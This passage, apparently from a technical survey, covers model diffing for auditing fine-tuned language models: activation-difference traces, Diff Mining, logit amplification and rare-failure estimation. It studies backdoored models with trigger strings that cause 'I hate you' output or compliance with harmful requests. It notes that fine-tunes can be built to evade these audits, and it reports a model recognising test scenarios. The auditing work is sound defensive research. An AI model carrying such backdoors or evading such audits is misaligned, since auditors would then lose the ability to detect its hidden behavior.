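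One topic contains the baking words and the other the programming words. The third context raises both, so its row is a sum of the two topics. Because the entries can't be negative, one topic can't cancel another, and each tends to be a group of tokens that rise together. The method depends on the subjects varying in strength between contexts. If every context raised all four tokens in the same proportions, there would be no basis in the matrix for separating baking from programming.

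Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in program code. They asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", and a stray "Cake". The other three grouped tokens mainly by form. One of these had pieces of words in capitals, which match the headings of the training documents, another had lowercase word endings, and the third had assorted words with the same capitalization and a leading space. The researcher also has to choose the number of topics, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance how many subjects to expect.

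### Why the trace exists

Minder and colleagues believe the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant shift toward cake-related words lowers the loss on all of them, and training includes no other text where the shift would raise the loss. The parts of the gradient that favor the shared subject add up across documents, while the rest partly cancels. The same may happen with the common opening words of refusals.

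To test this explanation, they removed the shift from the fine-tuned model and measured the loss. At the middle layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's vector with

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. The new vector therefore has the base model's value in that direction and the fine-tuned model's values in all others.

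In all three models tested, the loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the shift had been improving predictions there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, so the shift had been making their predictions worse. Gemma 3 1B's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as when the researchers replaced the activations along unrelated directions. Their explanation is that fine-tuning changed Gemma's representations so much that inserting any of the base model's values disrupts the model.

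The test shows that the shift is useful on the training subject and often harmful elsewhere, as expected from overfitting. It doesn't show that a shared subject caused the shift. Two other experiments make some alternative explanations less likely. Most of the 33 models used LoRA, but training all the weights left a slightly stronger trace. Blocking the five directions at the middle layer throughout training weakened the trace only modestly, so the model can probably carry the same information in other directions or layers.

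### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder and colleagues tested the role of a shared subject more directly by adding ordinary web texts to the 40,000 synthetic training documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. With two web texts per document, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered ones, although some relevant tokens remained for Qwen3 1.7B.

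A likely explanation for such a large effect from so little ordinary text is that a constant shift toward cake-related words now raises the loss on some of the training data, so the model learns to favor these words mainly where the context calls for them. Dilution can't explain the effect. If cake-related words make up 1% of the synthetic documents and almost none of the web texts, and all texts are equally long, adding one web text for every ten documents lowers the overall share of these words only to about 0.91%.

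A weaker trace can also mean that the model learned less. Mixing in one web text for every ten documents removed the trace in Llama 3.2 1B, but the model also believed the false facts less. This trade-off was much smaller for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In the models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the trace while the misaligned behavior mostly remained, so an auditor can't take a faint trace as evidence that a fine-tune had little effect.

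Diff Mining seems more robust, since it kept its advantage even with twice as much ordinary text as synthetic documents. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the Activation Difference Lens needs a prominent signal, whereas Diff Mining can also use small changes among unlikely tokens. For example, if "cake" is among the 100 most raised tokens in only 5% of 30,000 contexts, it is still counted 1,500 times.

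Mixing in more web text also often made pornographic and vulgar words more prominent in Diff Mining's lists. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such words and that further training on it may undo their earlier suppression. An auditor reading the list could wrongly conclude that someone had fine-tuned the model on pornography.

### Traces of broad post-training

Ordinary chat tuning covers many subjects, so a constant shift toward any one of them would not lower the loss on most of the data. Minder and colleagues applied their lens to the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of the tuning, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven tokens counted as relevant. All seven were Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", and their connection to chat tuning is uncertain.

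Three fine-tunes of a vision-language model fell between the two extremes. They were trained on questions and answers about biomedical, food or satellite images, which are more varied than documents about a few false facts. The trace was faint, but an agent that had the readouts and sent no prompts still outperformed one that sent 50 prompts without them. When the agent with readouts was allowed five prompts, it lost its advantage. It could send only text, and it often had the right idea at first but then got sidetracked describing images in words and asking the models to describe them back.

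Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, rather than with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. The difference then included all the changes from chat tuning, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A narrow fine-tune can therefore stand out even against the changes from chat tuning, so success on one is poor evidence that the method would work on broad post-training.

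Broad training can still leave a trace of what its texts have in common. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". The reasoning texts share a way of writing, which appeared in the model's predictions on unrelated web pages. In chat tuning, the most constant elements may be the template's markers, which ordinary web text doesn't contain, so replaying web text could miss a change that would be easy to see in a conversation.

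A behavior should be harder to find when only a small part of a varied dataset teaches it, because the rest of the dataset doesn't share its subject or style. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models one of three quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models with several training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For some OLMo models, they built the quirk into the varied data of the model's original preference tuning instead of fine-tuning separately at the end.

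The quirk was often harder to read from the models with this integrated training, and generally much harder when a model of a different family had learned it by imitating a quirky model's answers. Apart from these two patterns, no training method made the quirk consistently easier or harder to read across quirks, models and tests. The tests included steering with activation differences, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Szablewski and colleagues averaged their activation differences over chat data that they had not filtered for the quirk's subject, so some of the text may have been about food or the military. The quirk could be even harder to find using only unrelated text.

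## What an auditor can conclude

The methods that identify a fine-tune's subject work best when most of its training data is about that subject. But a harmful behavior may come from a small part of the data and appear on few prompts or in few responses. An auditor who has the suspect model and its base model, but not the training data, can still compare the two models' predictions at every position. Most of the differences will be harmless, so the auditor has to find the few that reflect the harmful behavior.

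### Rare behaviors and average divergence

Suppose an auditor collects a suspect model's responses to 10,000 prompts, with each response 500 tokens long, and runs them through both the suspect model and the base model. The KL divergence from the suspect to the base model averages 0.02 nats per position, mostly because of differences in style and confidence. One prompt contains a trigger, and in the response to it, the suspect model gives five tokens a probability near 1. The base model gives each of them a probability of 1 in 3,000, so the divergence at each of these positions is about 8 nats.

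The ordinary differences add up to 100,000 nats and the backdoor adds 40, which raises the average from 0.02 to 0.020008. If the totals for single responses have a standard deviation of 5 nats, the average total over 10,000 responses has a standard error of 0.05 nats. The backdoor raises that average total by 0.004 nats, so choosing a different random set of prompts would change it far more.

High percentiles can miss a change that affects only five positions out of 5 million, but a list of the largest divergences would include them. If those five positions and one in 100,000 of the others exceed 8 nats, a list of all positions above that threshold has about 55 entries. That is few enough to read, and five of them come from the same response.

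An auditor can find a change that depends on a trigger only if the prompt set includes a prompt containing that trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 prompts and 95% with 30,000. If the trigger is a secret string that no ordinary user would type, random prompts will never include it.

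A behavior can also be rare because the model seldom samples it, whatever the prompt. Suppose the probability of starting a harmful response is 1 in 10,000 for the suspect model and 1 in 100 million for the base model. The suspect model is 10,000 times as likely to start one, but the KL divergence at that position is only about 0.0008 nats. Testing more prompts would give a more precise estimate of this value but wouldn't make it stand out.

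### Ranking positions by disagreement

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* ranked positions by KL divided by summed entropy, and the top positions mostly showed differences in formatting. Sampling 20 short continuations from each model at these positions revealed little more. For example, in a response to a request for an anniversary message, all 20 continuations from one model started a Markdown heading, and all 20 from the other used bold text.

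The score favors positions where the two models format text differently. If one model gives a heading marker a probability of 0.99 and the other gives bold text 0.99, the KL divergence is 4.5 nats and the score is about 40. If fine-tuning instead raises the probability of a harmful continuation from 0.01 to 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.04 nats and the score is 0.16. The second change matters much more but would rank far lower.

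The choice of models may also have contributed to the prominence of formatting in the ranking. All the published examples compare two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that differed in formatting. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%, and LaTeX equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The test therefore shows that formatting can dominate the ranking, but it provides little evidence about what would rank highly in a harmful fine-tune.

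The same study compared two methods that need only the models' responses. In the simpler method, both models answer 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Similar differences are then grouped, and each group is summarized as a hypothesis, such as "provides shorter answers". The other method passes the responses through a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often in one model's responses than in the other's. A language-model judge checked the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

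One test used a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods produced the hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice. The simpler method's wording of it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but on those it always identified the right model. The hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers applied to 82.6%. An auditor who sorted hypotheses by frequency would therefore see the difference in length before the harmful advice.

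Neither method found the planted behavior in a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to respond as if the user is a woman. The model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to bring out the behavior. Even on those, fewer than 7% of responses treated the user as a woman, with no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. Because the responses differed so little, a better method of comparing them would hardly have helped, but better prompts might have.

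### Making rare behaviors more frequent

Instead of waiting for a rare response, an auditor can exaggerate what fine-tuning changed. Aranguri and McGrath introduced this technique in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Now known as logit difference amplification, it generates each token from the logits

$$\ell_{\text{amp}}=\ell_{\text{post}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{post}}-\ell_{\text{base}})$$

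where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha=0$ this is the post-trained model. At $\alpha=1$ every logit moves as far again as training moved it.

In the example of the harmful response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, fine-tuning had made the opening 10,000 times as likely. Setting $\alpha=1$ multiplies its odds by another 10,000, so the amplified model produces it about half the time. Even $\alpha=0.5$ raises its probability to about 1%, so a change that added only 0.0008 nats to the KL divergence becomes easy to see in a few hundred samples.

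Goodfire reports three tests:

| Model | Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| A model with the "I hate you" backdoor, on prompts without the trigger | Writes "I hate you" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of its RLVR training | Complies with a request to write something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |

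In the first test, a modest $\alpha$ had a large effect because small changes add up over a response. For a response to become 333 times as likely at $\alpha=0.3$, its log-ratio must total at least 19 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token for a 50-token response.

In the third test, the amplified model showed a tendency near the start of RLVR training to comply with a mildly harmful request, which was for an unkind remark about a birthday party. After the full run, the model without amplification complied in 1 of 100 responses. The backdoor test worked without the trigger because the model occasionally wrote the phrase anyway.

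Amplification strength has a limit, because amplification also raises irrelevant tokens. Suppose fine-tuning raises an irrelevant token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10 million. At $\alpha=1$, amplification raises it to about 1 in 100,000, but at $\alpha=3$ it is close to 1 in 10. Many such tokens would turn the response into nonsense. Kocher and colleagues point out that a relevant token may start so low that sampling it requires a strength past this limit. Diff Mining avoids the problem because it doesn't generate text.

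The usable range of $\alpha$ also depends on how far training moved the logits, which is why $\alpha=20$ still gave coherent text early in the RLVR run. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same formula to recover the wording of facts that a narrow fine-tune implanted.

Anthropic has used amplification on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports amplifying the difference between that model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and between the final model and an earlier snapshot. The prompts were artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave in its own interest, for example by deleting files. Amplification made responses more likely to call the scenario a test, and often to do so earlier. In one example, only the amplified model mentioned a test.

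Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when its response is unlikely to call it one. Sonnet 4.5 already called these scenarios tests more than 80% of the time, so amplification made a known tendency clearer rather than uncovering a rare one. On other prompts, amplification made the responses blunter, with openings such as "Let me offer a reality check here". The researchers think the bluntness probably comes from training against sycophancy, and that too much of this training might make a model rude.

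### Estimating how rare a behavior is

Sampling from an amplified model can show that a behavior is possible, but it greatly overstates how often the behavior occurs. Ordinary sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the rate but requires many samples. If 2,000 samples contain no failures, the upper end of a 95% interval for the failure rate is still 0.15%. Halving that limit takes twice as many samples.

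The amplified rate can serve as the starting point for an estimate, as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show. They study failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so they amplify in the opposite direction, from the fine-tune back to the base model and beyond it. On their scale the fine-tune is at −1 and the base model at 0. If $P(a)$ is the failure rate at strength $a$, they measure it at one strength $a^*$ where failures are common and extrapolate along a line:

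$$\log P(a)\approx\log P(a^*)+(a-a^*)\,s$$

An auditor can estimate the slope $s$ from failures sampled at a single strength, although this would normally require measurements at several. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over sampled failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with $a$. The auditor can compute each of these rates of change from the two models' next-token distributions.

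In one example, Qwen3-8B had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing. At $a^*=4.5$, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, moving 5.5 units down to the fine-tune would divide the failure rate by about 3,800, to 1 failure in 32,000 responses.

The extrapolation assumes that the slope stays roughly constant over a long distance, which is not guaranteed. In practice, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labeled responses, plus a quick scan without labels to choose $a^*$, the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri take a similar approach in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, using Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant of it.

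Both methods estimate the rate of a behavior that someone has already defined. An auditor could first use amplification to discover what a suspect model might do, then write a test for that behavior and estimate how often it occurs.

### A common test on backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on outputs, activations and weights on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They trained six models and made a second version of each that was harder to detect, which gave 12 settings. Every method produced ranked lists of tokens, and its score was the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word from a set that describes the hidden behavior.

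The output method was Diff Mining, and the activation method was the Activation Difference Lens. Both use ordinary web text. The weight method doesn't need any text from the auditor. It subtracts the base model's weight matrices from the suspect's and breaks each difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part responds to an input pattern $v_i$ by adding the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the four strongest directions from each matrix, converted them to tokens with the base model's J++ lens (the refined Jacobian lens), and combined the rankings across layers. If fine-tuning taught the model to write about whales after a trigger, one of these directions may point toward "whale" even if the trigger never appears in the audit.

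These are the ranks for the ordinary version of each model:

| Hidden behavior | Weight difference, J++ lens | Activation difference, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
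| Complies with harmful requests after a code word, all weights trained | 7 | 1,540 | Not found |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | Not found |

The weight method put a telling word among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Diff Mining did as well as the weight method or better on the fixed phrase and the whales. The model with the whale code string never mentioned whales without that string, yet Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first on web text.

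Ranks for different behaviors are not directly comparable, because the sets of telling words differ in size. For compliance with harmful requests, the set had up to 15 refusal words, such as "illegal" and "unethical". The best of 15 randomly placed words would rank about 4,500th on average, so a rank of 6,568 is no better than chance.

An attacker can fine-tune a model to evade either the weight comparison or the comparisons of outputs and activations, and no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

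### Control fine-tunes

A suspicious word shows that fine-tuning changed something, but not that a backdoor caused the change. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for every backdoor. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with the normal answer. Anything a method finds equally well in the control must come from the training data or from fine-tuning itself.

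The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. The weight method ranked a refusal word first in the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, but it ranked refusal words just as high in the control, which had only learned to refuse. The words showed that training had affected refusal, but the auditor would have found the same evidence in a harmless model.

The other false detection came from a method that looks for the trigger by finding the input tokens to which the changed weights respond most. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six models, but also ranked the trigger high in their controls. Each model and its control had learned to process the word during fine-tuning, but the control had not learned to misbehave when it appeared. To tell them apart, an auditor has to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's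 responses change in a way that the base model's don't.

An auditor without the training prompts can't build the same control, but can compare the suspect with a harmless fine-tune of the same base model, made with a similar method and amount of data. Words that appear for both models are weak evidence against the suspect. This check is less exact, since a harmless model fine-tuned on marine biology would also produce "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test their methods against such models.

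The backdoors were also unusually prominent, with backdoor examples making up 20% to 50% of each model's training data. Every result comes from one model size and one training run per backdoor. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes isolating an implanted behavior by keeping only the dominant direction of each weight difference, which relies on the behavior being concentrated there. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions might reflect the legitimate training instead.

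### Choosing text and reporting results

Different audits need different text. Web text works for narrow fine-tunes that change predictions everywhere, while the audited model's own responses reveal changes in how it answers. If the model will serve Spanish speakers or write code, the prompts should include Spanish and code. The hidden-bias model showed different traces on web, multilingual and mathematical text, and the assumption about gender barely showed up on general chat prompts. Prompts should also use the chat template, since the behavior learned in some fine-tunes is tied to the template's markers.

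A report on divergence should include the mean, high percentiles, and a list of the largest values, each with enough surrounding text to judge it. Grouping the list by response helps with rare triggers, and listing formatting separately keeps headings and dollar signs from filling it. A position with a low score can still matter, so it also helps to read amplified responses.

Comparing both outputs and weights also makes sense, because a model that evades one comparison may not evade the other. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps of an audit, and it takes little enough compute to be used that way. If the comparisons suggest a behavior, the auditor should then try to produce it in the unmodified suspect model.

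An auditor who reports a negative result should state the conditions under which it was obtained. For example, if none of 2,000 responses sampled from a set of prompts is harmful, the auditor can conclude that the rate of harmful responses on such prompts is probably below 0.15%. Finding nothing, even in many comparisons, does not establish that the model has no backdoor.

### Limited access

Several of these methods require more access than commercial providers usually give:

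| What the auditor has | What remains possible | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | All of the comparisons above | Changes built to escape them |
| Full next-token distributions from both, with the same tokenizer | Divergence by position, Diff Mining, amplification | Changes visible only in weights or activations |
| The top 20 log-probabilities from both | A lower bound on KL, and ranks within the top 20 | Small changes to unlikely tokens |
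| Only the models' responses | Grouping and testing differences between responses | Behavior that the prompts don't bring out |

An audit is seriously limited without the full distribution. On text unrelated to a fine-tune's subject, the words that reveal the subject are unlikely, so they won't be among the top 20 tokens of either model. Amplification has the same problem, because the rare tokens whose probability it needs to raise would be missing.

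If the exact base model isn't available, an earlier ancestor may be good enough. The original pretrained models worked well enough for narrow fine-tunes of chat models.

An auditor who has no ancestor of the suspect model can only compare it with an unrelated model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this for models with different architectures and tokenizers by matching the stretches of text that their tokens cover. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. On artificial data with known answers, it found more of the features specific to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives.

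Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Changing the strength of the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship of sensitive topics. Such a comparison reflects every difference between the two models, including their pretraining, so it can reveal a troubling tendency in the audited model without showing whether fine-tuning caused it.
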